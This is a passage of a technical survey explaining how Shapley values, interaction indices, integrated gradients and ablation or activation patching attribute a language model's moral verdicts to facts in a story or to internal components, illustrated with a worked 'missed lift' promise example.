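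Fairness often has this "exactly one" structure. Suppose two pupils narrowly fail an exam for the same reason. A teacher who lets only one of them resit it acts unfairly, while letting both or neither resit is fair. The verdict depends entirely on who resits, yet when both do, each pupil's resit gets a Shapley value of zero, because it raises the probability of "wrong" by 0.90 when it is added first and lowers it by 0.90 when it is added second.

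A defender of Shapley values can correctly reply that zero is the right score here, because the full case and the baseline get the same verdict and there is no difference to explain. If only one pupil resits, that resit gets the full 0.90. The zero also depends on the choice of baseline, and against the average of the four cases each resit would get −0.225. A score of zero therefore does not mean that the model treats a consideration as irrelevant, although most people would read it that way.

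Logicians have shown that such failures are common enough to matter in principle. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal explanation, which is a set of features that guarantees the output but would no longer do so if any one of them were removed. Both resits are therefore relevant to the verdict "not wrong". *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that relevant features can have Shapley values of zero while irrelevant ones have nonzero values. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

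An irrelevant feature can get a nonzero Shapley value. Suppose that a model answers "wrong" if and only if the driver lied or broke a promise. This driver lied but had promised nothing. The lie guarantees the verdict, so the lack of a promise is irrelevant. But if the calculation fills in unknown facts by averaging over all four possible cases, the lie gets 0.375 and the lack of a promise gets −0.125. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes such results to counting sets of features that should be excluded. One could also say that Shapley values measure something other than this kind of relevance, since the lack of a promise makes "wrong" less likely only for someone who does not yet know about the lie.

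### Other objections and the replies to them

Kumar and colleagues add several objections that do not depend on odd models, including one about models that multiply features. For example, Kagan suggests that blame might be harm multiplied by responsibility. A harm of 10 with a responsibility of 0.1 then gives a blame of 1, and so does a harm of 1 with a responsibility of 1. If the baseline is zero for both features, harm and responsibility each get a Shapley value of 0.5 in both cases. The scores are therefore the same for a disaster that was barely the agent's fault and a minor harm that was entirely the agent's fault. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that if a model multiplies independent features that average zero, every feature gets an equal share whatever its value.

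Another objection is that shares depend on how one counts the features. Suppose the missed-lift story states the promise in two sentences, and either sentence alone has the full effect. With three features instead of two, each statement of the promise gets 0.077, or 0.153 together, which is less than the 0.19 that a single statement gets. The stranding's share rises from 0.29 to 0.33, although nothing about the model or the driver has changed. In log-odds, where the interaction is negative, the promise's share rises slightly with the repetition, from 1.54 to 1.59. Stories often mention important facts more than once, so researchers should group sentences that state the same fact before computing Shapley values.

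Kumar and colleagues also doubt that averages over all orders match what people want from an explanation. They cite a philosopher's example of beetles that grow long wings at a certain temperature if they have either of two mutations. People asked why a beetle has long wings prefer to mention the temperature, which is necessary, over either mutation, which is not. If long wings count as 1 and all three factors start out absent, the temperature gets a Shapley value of 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6, which matches this preference. But part of the objection stands, because these fractions don't show that the temperature is necessary.

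The objection has more force when someone wants to act on the numbers. A driver might ask how much less severely the model would have judged him if he had made no promise. The answer is 0.30, the drop in severity from removing the promise from the actual case. The Shapley value of 0.19 averages this with the effect of a promise to someone who was not stranded, which is not what happened.

Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the axioms single out one rule for a given table v but don't determine how to obtain v from a model. The many published methods differ in how they represent a missing feature. One popular version fills in missing features with values typical of similar cases. In a test on a linear model of diabetes progression, it gave credit to seven features that the model did not use, because they were correlated with features that it did use. Sundararajan and Najmi propose setting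 missing features to their values in a single baseline case instead, as in the missed-lift calculation. They prove that this version is also unique, but the proof requires further axioms, for example that a feature's units of measurement must not affect its share.

Defenders of attribution have largely accepted these points and drawn a milder conclusion. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of 105 works, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and that many well-known failures come from unreported ones. They think the question of which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually a question of which axioms one prefers. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind each result. The checklist is sensible and would prevent some misreadings like the diabetes one, but it does not help with the three test models,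 because a reader who knew every choice behind a score of 0.45 would still not know which model produced it.

It is also unclear whether Shapley values help people reason better. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of the Shapley value with 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed cases such as financial transactions. Across 3,735 reviews, none of the versions made decisions more accurate than having no explanation, but the explanations made people more confident. Decisions about fraud can be checked against a right answer, which is usually not possible when someone uses Shapley values to judge whether a model weighs promises properly.

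### Reporting the interaction separately

The simplest remedy is to stop dividing the joint part. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, describe the standard expansion, known as the *Möbius transform*, which has a term for every fact, every pair, every triple and so on. The term for a set T is

m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |U|) × v(U)

where the sum runs over every subset U of T, including T itself and the empty set. For a pair, this is the interaction contrast from epidemiology. With P and S equal to 1 if the promise and the stranding are present and 0 if not, the missed lift becomes

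probability of "wrong" = 0.02 + 0.08 P + 0.18 S + 0.22 PS

This expansion reproduces all four probabilities, whereas the Shapley values reproduce only those for neither feature and for both. Adding the promise's Shapley value of 0.19 to the baseline of 0.02 gives 0.21 for a promise without a stranding, but the model's actual probability is 0.10. The expansion also distinguishes the three test models, as the last two columns of their table show.

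Epidemiologists use the same decomposition to say how much of a joint effect is due to each exposure. VanderWeele and Knol divide it into the effect of one factor alone, the effect of the other alone and the interaction. In the missed lift, the promise accounts for 0.08/0.48, or 17% of the rise, the stranding for 38% and their interaction for 46%. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

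They also divide the joint effect of smoking and a genetic variant on lung cancer risk, using real data from 1,836 patients and 1,452 other people. The variant alone accounts for 0.8% of the excess risk, smoking alone for 51.4% and their interaction for 47.8%. The Shapley value would split the interaction equally, attributing about 25% of the excess risk to the variant. A reader would reasonably conclude from that figure that the variant is dangerous by itself, although it has almost no effect on people who have never smoked.

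These percentages are easy to read only when the interaction is positive and the joint effect is well above zero. In log-odds, the percentages for the missed lift are 44% for the promise, 64% for the stranding and −8% for the interaction. For the two resits, the joint effect is zero, so the percentages are undefined. Reporting the terms themselves is safer.

With more than two facts, the full expansion becomes long, and several methods summarise it. The *Shapley interaction index* averages two facts' interaction contrast over every setting of the other facts, using weights like those of the ordinary Shapley value. *Faith-Shap* (2022) chooses scores for single facts and small groups that together best predict the verdicts on all versions of the story, while matching the verdicts on the bare and full versions exactly. The paper proves that only one set of weights does this and also satisfies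 versions of Shapley's axioms for groups. When only single facts are scored, Faith-Shap gives the ordinary Shapley values.

For the missed lift, the Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap both give the pair a score of 0.22, but their single-fact scores differ. The index's single-fact scores are the Shapley values, 0.19 and 0.29, which already include the interaction, so adding the pair score counts it twice and gives a total of 0.70. Faith-Shap gives single-fact scores of 0.08 and 0.18, which add up to 0.48 with the pair score. A reader therefore needs to know which method produced the scores before adding them together.

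Summaries can also mislead. Suppose a model answers "wrong" with probability 0.95 if the driver promised the lift, the passenger is stranded and the driver has no excuse, and with probability 0.05 in every other case. The full expansion has one term, 0.90 for the three facts together. If we restrict Faith-Shap to single facts and pairs, it gives each pair 0.45 and each single fact −0.15. The six scores correctly add up to 0.90. But no fact ever lowers the probability, and the negative scores appear only because the method has no three-way term to describe a three-way pattern.

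Baniecki and colleagues propose directional scores that measure how much one feature changes the attribution of another. With Shapley values, these scores can't reveal which fact is the reason and which the modifier, because the influence is the same in both directions. Adding the stranding raises the promise's attribution from 0.08 to 0.19, and adding the promise raises the stranding's from 0.18 to 0.29, an increase of 0.11 in each case. Baniecki and colleagues note that this symmetry is built into the Shapley version, whereas versions that use a model's gradients can be asymmetric.

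### Stories with many facts

The full expansion is manageable for ten moral considerations that a researcher has written into a story. It has 1,024 terms, including 45 pairs and 120 triples. It becomes harder to manage when the units are sentences or words. A text of 100 words has about 79 million groups of up to five words, and 2^100 versions.

Recent methods rely on *sparsity*, the observation that only a few of these groups matter much. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning changes language models, found that the vast majority of interactions were close to zero. If that holds, methods can search for the few large interactions without measuring the rest.

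*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) finds large interactions between words by borrowing from the theory of error-correcting codes. The method hides chosen combinations of words from the model and records how the output changes. It chooses the combinations so that each large interaction leaves a recognisable trace in the results, then identifies the interactions from these traces, much as a receiver recovers a message from a noisy signal. Earlier interaction methods could handle about 20 features, while SPEX can handle about 1,000. To find interactions of up to five features among 100, it needs about 20,000 model calls.

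The standard test of such methods hides random parts of the text and uses R² to measure how well the scores predict the model's output. R² is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. On film reviews and two question-answering tasks, SPEX predicted the outputs up to about 20% better than methods that score features one at a time. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the single-feature methods gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX identified the double negative.

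Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of model calls by a factor of about ten. They noticed that large interactions tend to come in hierarchies. If three words matter together, pairs of those words usually matter too. Decision trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX trains a set of them to predict the language model's responses to the masked text, then reads the interactions off the trees. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the accuracy of the predictions. They report that on tasks like these, Shapley values had an R² below zero, which is worse than guessing the average. This also happens in the "exactly one" test model, where Shapley values have an R² of −1 because they predict no change when either fact is present alone. For the missed lift, their R² is 0.82.

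The hierarchy has been observed in tasks such as judging the tone of a review, but moral verdicts may not follow it. "Exactly one" has no hierarchy in ProxySPEX's sense. Each resit has no effect when averaged over whether the other pupil resits, so neither is useful on its own to a tree that picks the most useful single fact first. A method that assumes hierarchy could therefore miss considerations of equal treatment in particular, and a researcher who suspects they matter should test the relevant pairs directly.

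*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, the newest method in this line. ProxySHAP also uses trees, but it extracts the interactions from them much faster and can correct for the trees' errors by estimating what they missed. Across 54 datasets of text, images, tables and other data, it had lower error than ProxySPEX and the best earlier alternative, whether it used few or many model calls. The correction becomes less reliable as the groups of features get larger. For a fixed number of calls, the bound on its variance is proportional to the number of features for pairs and to the square of that number for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features.

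Kang and colleagues included one moral case, a variant of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading *away* from five people tied to the track, and the reader could pull a lever to change its direction, at the risk of a muscle strain. The model must answer whether it is true or false that one should not pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered "false" 92.1% of the time, although pulling the lever can only do harm.

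Shapley values identified the two occurrences of "trolley" as the words that most pushed the model towards its mistake. SPEX found a four-way interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had over-learned the original puzzle, in which pulling the lever saves five people, and was responding to the familiar combination of words. The interaction supports this explanation better than the single-word scores do, since "trolley" would also score badly if the model were reacting to that word alone. But the interaction is still only a pattern among words in one prompt. If the explanation is right, the model should do better on the same story told with a runaway cart and a switch.

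## Integrated gradients

Shapley values compare versions of a story in which each consideration is either present or absent. *Integrated gradients* needs far fewer runs of the model, but it relies on states between absence and presence, which are hard to interpret for a moral consideration.

### Why the slope at the input is not enough

A *gradient* is a list of slopes, one for each input. Each slope shows how fast the output changes when that input increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Slopes require inputs that vary by degrees, so let p (promise) and s (stranding) run from 0, where the fact is absent, to 1, where it is present. The earlier formula for the missed lift then becomes a smooth function:

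f(p, s) = 0.02 + 0.08p + 0.18s + 0.22ps

The slope is 0.08 + 0.22s for the promise and 0.18 + 0.22p for the stranding. In the full case, the slopes are 0.30 and 0.40, the same as when removing one fact at a time. They again add up to 0.70 instead of 0.48.

Gradients fail more badly when the output has *saturated*, meaning that increasing an input further no longer changes the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. If x is 2, the slope is zero, so the gradient attributes none of the output to x, although all of it is due to x.

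Nearly certain verdicts have this saturation problem. If a model's probability of "wrong" is q, the slope of q with respect to the log-odds is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.50 but only 0.002 at 0.998. When a model is almost sure that Smith was wrong to drown his cousin, the gradient of the probability is therefore tiny for every fact, including the drowning. Measuring the verdict in log-odds removes this flattening, but a network can also saturate in its earlier layers.

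### Adding up the slopes

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed averaging the slopes along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x. The score of input i is

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the distance covered so far, and ∂F/∂xᵢ is the slope of the output F with respect to input i at that point. The integral is the average slope, and the first bracket is the total change in the input. In the saturated example, x changes by 2, with a slope of 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the correct total.

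In the missed lift, p and s both equal α along the line. The promise gets

∫₀¹ (0.08 + 0.22α) dα = 0.08 + 0.11 = 0.19

and the stranding gets 0.18 + 0.11 = 0.29. These are also the two Shapley values.

The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′). This property is called *completeness*, and it is the same requirement as efficiency for Shapley values. It holds because each tiny step along the line changes the output by the sum, over all inputs, of slope times distance moved. Adding up one input's contributions over all the steps gives its score, and adding up every input's contributions gives the total change in the output. The same argument works for any smooth path between the same endpoints, so completeness is no reason to prefer a straight one.

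A computer approximates the integral by adding the slopes at a finite number of points. With 20 evenly spaced points that include the endpoint but not the baseline, the missed-lift scores are 0.196 and 0.296, and their total is about 2% too high. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the total and adding steps if it is inaccurate.

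Integrated gradients can also give a score of zero to an input that matters away from the path. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes a function whose output is flat along the entire line, so every score is zero. The scores still correctly add up to the change in the output, which is also zero.

### When the split differs from the Shapley split

On a square with sides p and s, the Shapley value averages the two routes along the edges, while integrated gradients follows the diagonal. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, proved that the two methods agree for all endpoints exactly when the function is the sum of a *multilinear* part and an additive part. In the multilinear part, no term contains a variable raised to a power above 1. In the additive part, each variable contributes separately. The function used for the missed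 lift is multilinear, so the two methods agree on it.

Baniecki and colleagues use the function x₁ + x₁·x₂² to show how integrated gradients and the Shapley value can differ. If both variables go from 0 to 1, both methods credit the first term to x₁. In the second term, the slope for x₁ is x₂², which equals α² on the diagonal, where x₁ = x₂ = α, and averages 1/3. The slope for x₂ is 2x₁x₂, which equals 2α² and averages 2/3. Integrated gradients therefore gives one third of the interaction to x₁ and two thirds to x₂, while the Shapley value, which uses only the corners of the square, gives half to each.

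The same thing can happen in the missed lift. In the following table, all three joint terms give the same four probabilities when p and s are 0 or 1 and differ only at values in between.

| Joint term | Promise | Stranding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22ps | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 0.22ps² | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 0.22p²s | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Higher powers would push the promise's score towards 0.08 or 0.30, the credit it gets when added first or last. Two models could therefore give the same verdict on every version of every story and still get different attribution scores.

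Some curves in the function have only a small effect on the scores. If the promise and the stranding combine multilinearly in log-odds and we then convert the result to a probability, the scores are 0.189 and 0.291, almost exactly the Shapley values. But nobody knows in advance how sharply a language model's output curves between two inputs.

Some researchers regard the sensitivity to shape as an advantage. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, show that integrated gradients divides the credit for any product of powers in proportion to the exponents. With a baseline of zero, x₁ gets 100/101 of the credit for x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂. They find this fairer than the Shapley value's equal split, because x₁ clearly contributes more to the product. The argument is persuasive if x₁ is a quantity, such as the number of hours a passenger waited. It has little force if x₁ is a fact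 that is either true (1) or false (0), because the exponent changes the result only at values that x₁ can't take.

Sundararajan and colleagues are more cautious. In their example, the output is the smaller of two inputs, the first going from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. The first input is smaller all along the line, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit, while the Shapley value gives each input half. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

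Neither method can distinguish a model that needs both facts from one for which either is enough. If the function treats the two facts interchangeably, integrated gradients always gives them equal scores, so each fact gets 0.45 in both test models. A related method, *integrated Hessians*, scores pairs by measuring how quickly one input's slope changes with another input, but it reports part of each interaction as an individual effect. For the missed lift, where the joint term is 0.22ps, it gives 0.135 to the promise, 0.235 to the stranding and only 0.11 to the pair. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn correct this by assigning the whole interaction to the pair, which then gets 0.22.

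### Half a promise

A language model begins by converting each token into a *vector*, a long list of numbers. Integrated gradients moves all of these vectors together from a starting point, often zeros, to their actual values. Halfway from zero, the vectors for "promised", "drive" and "stranded" are all half their actual length, and no text produces such an input. A photograph at half brightness is still a photograph, but these halved vectors don't describe a case. A driver who says "I'll try to come" may have made a weak promise, but the vectors for those words need not be near the midpoint between "promised" and zero.

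Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the all-zero input is not valid text. They defend it because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero represents the limit of unimportance. That may justify starting at zero, but the points between zero and the actual input need a separate defence. Sarpong and Commey warn that a path from zero can begin outside the range of the data, where training does not constrain the gradients. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes that an attribution is faithful only if the model's training covered the kind of altered input that defines it, but ordinary language models are not trained on the shortened word vectors along this path.

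One remedy is to use a path whose intermediate points lie close to actual words in the model's vocabulary, as Sanyal and Ren (2021) do in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*. They tested this on three small language models that classified reviews as positive or negative, using three sets of reviews, and it did better than standard integrated gradients in eight of the nine combinations. For DistilBERT on one set of film reviews, removing the 20% of words that their method scored highest lowered the probability of the predicted answer by 0.31, compared with 0.25 for standard integrated gradients. A later variant, *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024), spaces the points evenly before moving each to a nearby word.

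But a string of real words is not necessarily a meaningful sentence. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) makes the same point about genetics, where every position can hold a valid value even though nobody has the resulting combination. It therefore builds the path from genotypes that people in the study have. Someone studying promises could similarly write a series of coherent stories in which the driver says he might come, then says he will, then promises to, and finally swears to it. A reader could judge each step, but the researcher would have to compare the model's verdicts on the stories instead of using gradients.

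*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues against moving every word at once, and instead moves one word while keeping the rest of the sentence intact. It also recommends starting from the "mask" token, which some models learn to treat as a gap. This keeps the inputs closer to real text. But by completeness, each word's score before any rescaling equals the change in output when that word alone is masked, which could be computed with just two runs of the model. Interactions between words would also be counted twice, as they are when one fact is removed at a time.

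The path may also be less useful than its popularity suggests. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compared attribution methods on six open language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using one test of English and one of German–English translation. It blanked out the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the probability of the correct next token fell. Integrated gradients with 20 steps was the best method in one of the 12 combinations of model and test. Multiplying the gradient at the actual input by the input, which requires no path, did clearly better than integrated gradients in six combinations, about equally well in five and worse in one. The models are small and the tests involve word prediction rather than moral judgment, but these results give little reason to assume that the extra steps improve a moral attribution.

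Evidence from images also suggests that researchers have paid too much attention to the path. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, note that changing the path between fixed endpoints can only move credit between features, and only if those features interact. They tested curved paths that image-generating models had produced to keep the intermediate images realistic. Across three datasets and two classifiers, straightening these paths worked as well or better. Starting from random noise instead of a black image helped more, and averaging over several noise images ranked first on seven of nine measures. Text could be different, since blended images are easier to interpret than blended words. Still, anyone who reports an improvement from a new path should check that it did not come from a new baseline.

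### From tokens to considerations

Integrated gradients gives a score to every number in every token's vector. Researchers add these to get a score for each token, then add the scores of the tokens that express a consideration. If the driver "gave her his word", the promise's score is the sum over those four words. Because all the vectors move together, grouping the words before or after the calculation gives the same sum. With Shapley values, the timing of the grouping can change the result, as the example with two statements of the promise showed.

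The sum can be right when the individual scores are misleading. Suppose the story says the driver "had not promised", and the model handles the negation correctly. Let p now be 1 if the word "promised" is present and 0 if it is absent, define n the same way for "not", and suppose the probability of "wrong" is 0.02 + 0.08p(1 − n). With a baseline in which both words are absent, integrated gradients gives "promised" a score of 0.04 and "not" a score of −0.04. The phrase correctly gets a total of zero, but a reader who looked only at the highlighted word "promised" would think the model had counted a promise against the driver.

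Implied considerations are harder to detect because no words state them. "The last bus had gone" implies both that the passenger was stranded and that the hour was late. A high score for the sentence shows that the model used it, but not which implication mattered. Adding "and her sister drove her home" would help separate the two, because it removes the stranding but leaves the hour unchanged. But the researcher would then be comparing two versions of the story, which does not require integrated gradients.

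When a consideration is spread over a passage, the researcher has to decide which tokens belong to it. The driver may offer the lift in the second sentence, say "count on me" in the fifth and break the promise, referred to only as "it", in the ninth. The words "he let her down" could belong to the promise, the harm or both. Counting shared words twice makes the scores for the considerations add up to more than the total. Adding absolute values stops positive and negative scores from cancelling, but it favours considerations that take more words to express.

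A token's position can also affect its score. *Jacobian Scopes* found high scores for tokens near the start of a prompt and attributed them to language models' known tendency to direct attention there regardless of what the tokens mean. If the promise comes in the first sentence, moving it later in the story would show how much of its score comes from its position.

### Features that cause one another

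Integrated gradients moves each input feature independently, even if one causes another in the real world. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) changes the path to account for this. The method needs a diagram of which features cause which, and a second model that predicts each feature from its causes. It splits a feature's score into a direct effect and an indirect effect through the features it influences.

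On artificial data with 100 to 1,000 features and known causal effects, the method ranked the features that had no causes of their own almost perfectly. A causal version of the Shapley value came close but took hours instead of minutes. On simulated gene activity, the new method was the best at finding the genes that controlled the others. On real blood cells treated with interferon, a protein involved in immune responses, it ranked genes known to regulate the response higher than two standard methods did, but those methods were better at finding the genes whose activity changed most. Performance fell when the causal diagram lacked real links or had them backwards, but extra links did little harm. The artificial data came from additive relationships and the model was linear, so that test does not show how the method divides credit among interacting features.

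For moral verdicts, the method would often measure the wrong thing. In the found stories, 80% of passengers with a promise were stranded, compared with 20% of the others, so the second model would predict that a promise raises the probability of stranding by 0.6. Suppose a language model ignored promises completely and raised the probability of "wrong" by 0.40 for a stranded passenger. If the diagram showed promises causing strandings, the method would attribute 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24 of that increase to the promise and 0.16 to the stranding. Michiels and colleagues accept this consequence, describing their method as true to the data rather than to the model, and not meant for debugging a model's quirks. It is better suited to studying how much harm broken promises do than to studying what a model responds to.

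### Cost and internal components

The best argument for integrated gradients is how little computation it needs. The number of steps does not grow with the number of inputs, so 100 steps give a score to every token in a 500-token story. Even a single Shapley order would need about 500 runs, and one order is far too few for a reliable average. Each step requires running the model and computing a gradient, which took 0.069 and 0.027 seconds respectively in an example in *Jacobian Scopes*. A hundred steps would take about ten seconds at that rate. The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's interface.

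Scores that take little compute are useful for finding things that nobody thought to test. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a system that classified questions by the type of answer they needed, they found that the system treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. A name that raised the probability of "wrong" across many moral stories would be equally worth finding. A researcher could then change the name in the stories and see whether the verdicts changed, so the finding would not depend on blended vectors.

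The method also extends to a model's internal components. Sarpong and Commey describe a version called *conductance*, which scores a neuron by combining, at each point on the path, how steeply the neuron changes with the inputs and how steeply the output changes with the neuron. The scores of all the neurons in a layer add up to the total change in the output, but only if everything that affects the output passes through those neurons. In most language models, information can bypass them through the running sum of the components' outputs, so a complete account has to include that route.

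Intermediate values are less strange for a neuron than for a promise, because neurons take many values in ordinary use. A particular combination of half-strength neurons may still never occur, and the researcher still has to choose the input where the path starts. But they could use the two versions of the missed lift, with and without the promise, as endpoints and score thousands of neurons in a few dozen steps. The highest-scoring neurons would then be candidates for activation patching, which replaces a component's value with its value from another prompt and reruns the model to see whether the verdict changes.

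## Ablating text and model components

Researchers ablate both the facts in a prompt and the parts of the model that process them. Removing one fact or component at a time can mislead, because what each contributes depends on which others are present.

### Removing facts from a story

In the missed lift example, removing one fact causes a fall of 0.30 and removing the other causes a fall of 0.40, but removing both causes a fall of only 0.48. The separate falls add up to 0.70 because each includes the facts' joint effect of 0.22. Each is still a correct measure of what happens when only that fact is removed.

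The opposite error occurs when either fact is enough. The table compares the missed lift with the three test models from the discussion of Shapley values. Each entry is the fall in the probability of "wrong" from the case with both facts.

| Model | Remove one fact | Sum of the two single removals | Remove both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed lift | 0.30 or 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Both needed | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.90 |
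| Either suffices | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Exactly one | −0.90 | −1.80 | 0 |

With the "either suffices" model, deleting either fact alone has no effect, so a researcher who deleted one fact at a time might conclude that neither matters. Kagan warned against this kind of inference. Deleting both facts together produces the fall of 0.90.

Unlike Shapley values, single removals distinguish the "both needed" model from the "either suffices" model. They also show that each resit matters in the "exactly one" model.

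Subtracting the sum of the single removals from the joint removal gives the interaction with its sign reversed. For the missed lift, this is 0.48 − 0.70 = −0.22. Facts that reinforce each other when added overlap when removed, while facts that can replace each other do more damage when removed together. (In log-odds, where the promise and the stranding dampen each other, the single removals fall slightly short of the joint one.)

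Removing facts in pairs may not be enough to show which ones matter to the model. Suppose a driver broke a promise, lied about it and left the passenger stranded, and any one of these would earn the same verdict. The verdict then changes only if the researcher removes all three. Testing every pair and triple in a story with ten facts takes many runs. A shortcut is to delete the fact that seems most damning and, without restoring it, retest the other nine one at a time. If removing a fact changes the verdict now but didn't before, that fact could support the verdict in place of the deleted one. In the driver's case, this works only if the researcher deletes two of the faults first.

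### Replacing a component's output

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, it keeps a vector called the *hidden state*, and the components in each layer add their outputs to it. These components are *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons, which transform the information already there. For example, at the end of a moral prompt, a head might bring in information about the word "promised". Even a small model such as Llama-3.2-1B has 512 heads.

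To ablate a head, researchers overwrite its output and let the rest of the model run as usual. They can replace the output with zeros, with the head's average output over many prompts, or, in activation patching, with its output on one other prompt. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, describes patching as an experiment with two prompts and three runs. In the missed-lift example, a researcher would run the model on the story with and without the promise and save the heads' outputs. The researcher would then rerun the story without the promise, replacing one head's output with the one saved from the story with the promise. If the probability of "wrong" rose from 0.20 towards 0.50, that head's saved output would carry some information about the promise.

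Patching is more precise than the alternatives because the researcher chooses what differs between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". Copying activity from an Italian translation locates components that track the language. To find components that track the landmark, the researcher would copy activity from a sentence about the Louvre instead. Setting a head's output to zero disrupts everything the head carries. Zero also has no special meaning for a component, so they consider replacing the output with an average slightly more principled.

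*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts these replacements on one scale, where a neuron's original value is a dose of +1 and its value from the opposite prompt is a dose of −1. Suppose a neuron's activity is 4 if the driver made a promise and 2 if he did not. Replacing 4 with 2, a dose of −1, removes exactly the difference that the promise makes. Replacing it with 0, a dose of −3, changes the activity by twice as much and gives the neuron a value it has in neither story. Replacing it with an average of 3.5, a dose of +0.5, changes the activity by only a quarter as much as replacing it with 2. A researcher who tried all three could therefore find three different effects for one neuron.

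The direction of patching also matters. Copying a component's activity from the story with the promise into the story without it tests whether that component is enough to restore the harsher verdict. Copying in the other direction tests whether the harsher verdict depends on that component. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit in which component C depends on A and B. If C requires both, restoring only one does nothing, but disrupting either one has an effect. If either one is enough, restoring one has an effect, but disrupting only one does nothing.

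Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this difference to sort the connections inside a model. They searched both by disrupting connections and by restoring them. Connections that mattered only when disrupted belonged to AND gates, where every input is necessary. Those that mattered only when restored belonged to OR gates, where any one input is enough. Those that mattered in both searches were additive. OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often linked paths for different functions that were all necessary.

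This sorting needs a threshold for what counts as an effect. With a threshold of 0.20, the promise and the stranding in the missed lift case form an AND gate, because removing either one has a large enough effect (0.30 and 0.40) and adding either one does not (0.08 and 0.18). With a threshold of 0.10, the stranding becomes additive and the promise is left as the only input to an AND gate, which makes little sense. Chen and colleagues describe a similar problem that arises when their two searches use mismatched scales, and propose a score for detecting it.

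### When other components compensate

Ablating a single component often has a small effect because other components partly compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described this after removing one attention layer at a time. The compensation occurred even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with losses. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70%, so a component that added 1 to a logit would seem to add only 0.3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models also partly compensate for the loss of many individual attention heads in later layers.

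The best-studied case is GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model, completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads are responsible for much of this output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one by 2.57, and that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' individual effects would suggest.

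Gong and colleagues find backups with the same shortcut they used for the story with ten facts. They remove the main heads, then measure how much this increases the effect of removing each remaining head. The change in a head's effect is the sum of all its interactions with the removed heads, so they don't have to measure each interaction separately. Ranking heads by this change placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other trios of heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method was not just finding heads that matter in any damaged model.

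Ahmad and colleagues doubt that backups switch on at all. They argue that some components constantly oppose the main signal in proportion to its strength, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition. They tested this on true-or-false judgments in four models by varying the strength of the signal from one or two core neurons. In Gemma-2-9B, one later neuron counted against the correct answer by 2.1 in the intact model, but counted in its favour by up to 3.9 as they weakened and then reversed the core signal. Of the 81 later neurons and directions they studied, 52 opposed the signal in this way and 16 reinforced it.

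Their best evidence is that straight lines fitted to three doses predicted the effects of intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A backup that stayed idle until the main signal failed would have produced a bend. But they had selected components associated with words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) traced 0.51 of the 0.97 logits recovered after removing ten heads in GPT-2 XL to components outside the group known for suppressing predicted words. Weaker suppression by that group therefore can't explain the whole recovery, though some of the other components could be counterweights too. Whether the recovery comes from backups or counterweights, removing one component understates its contribution.

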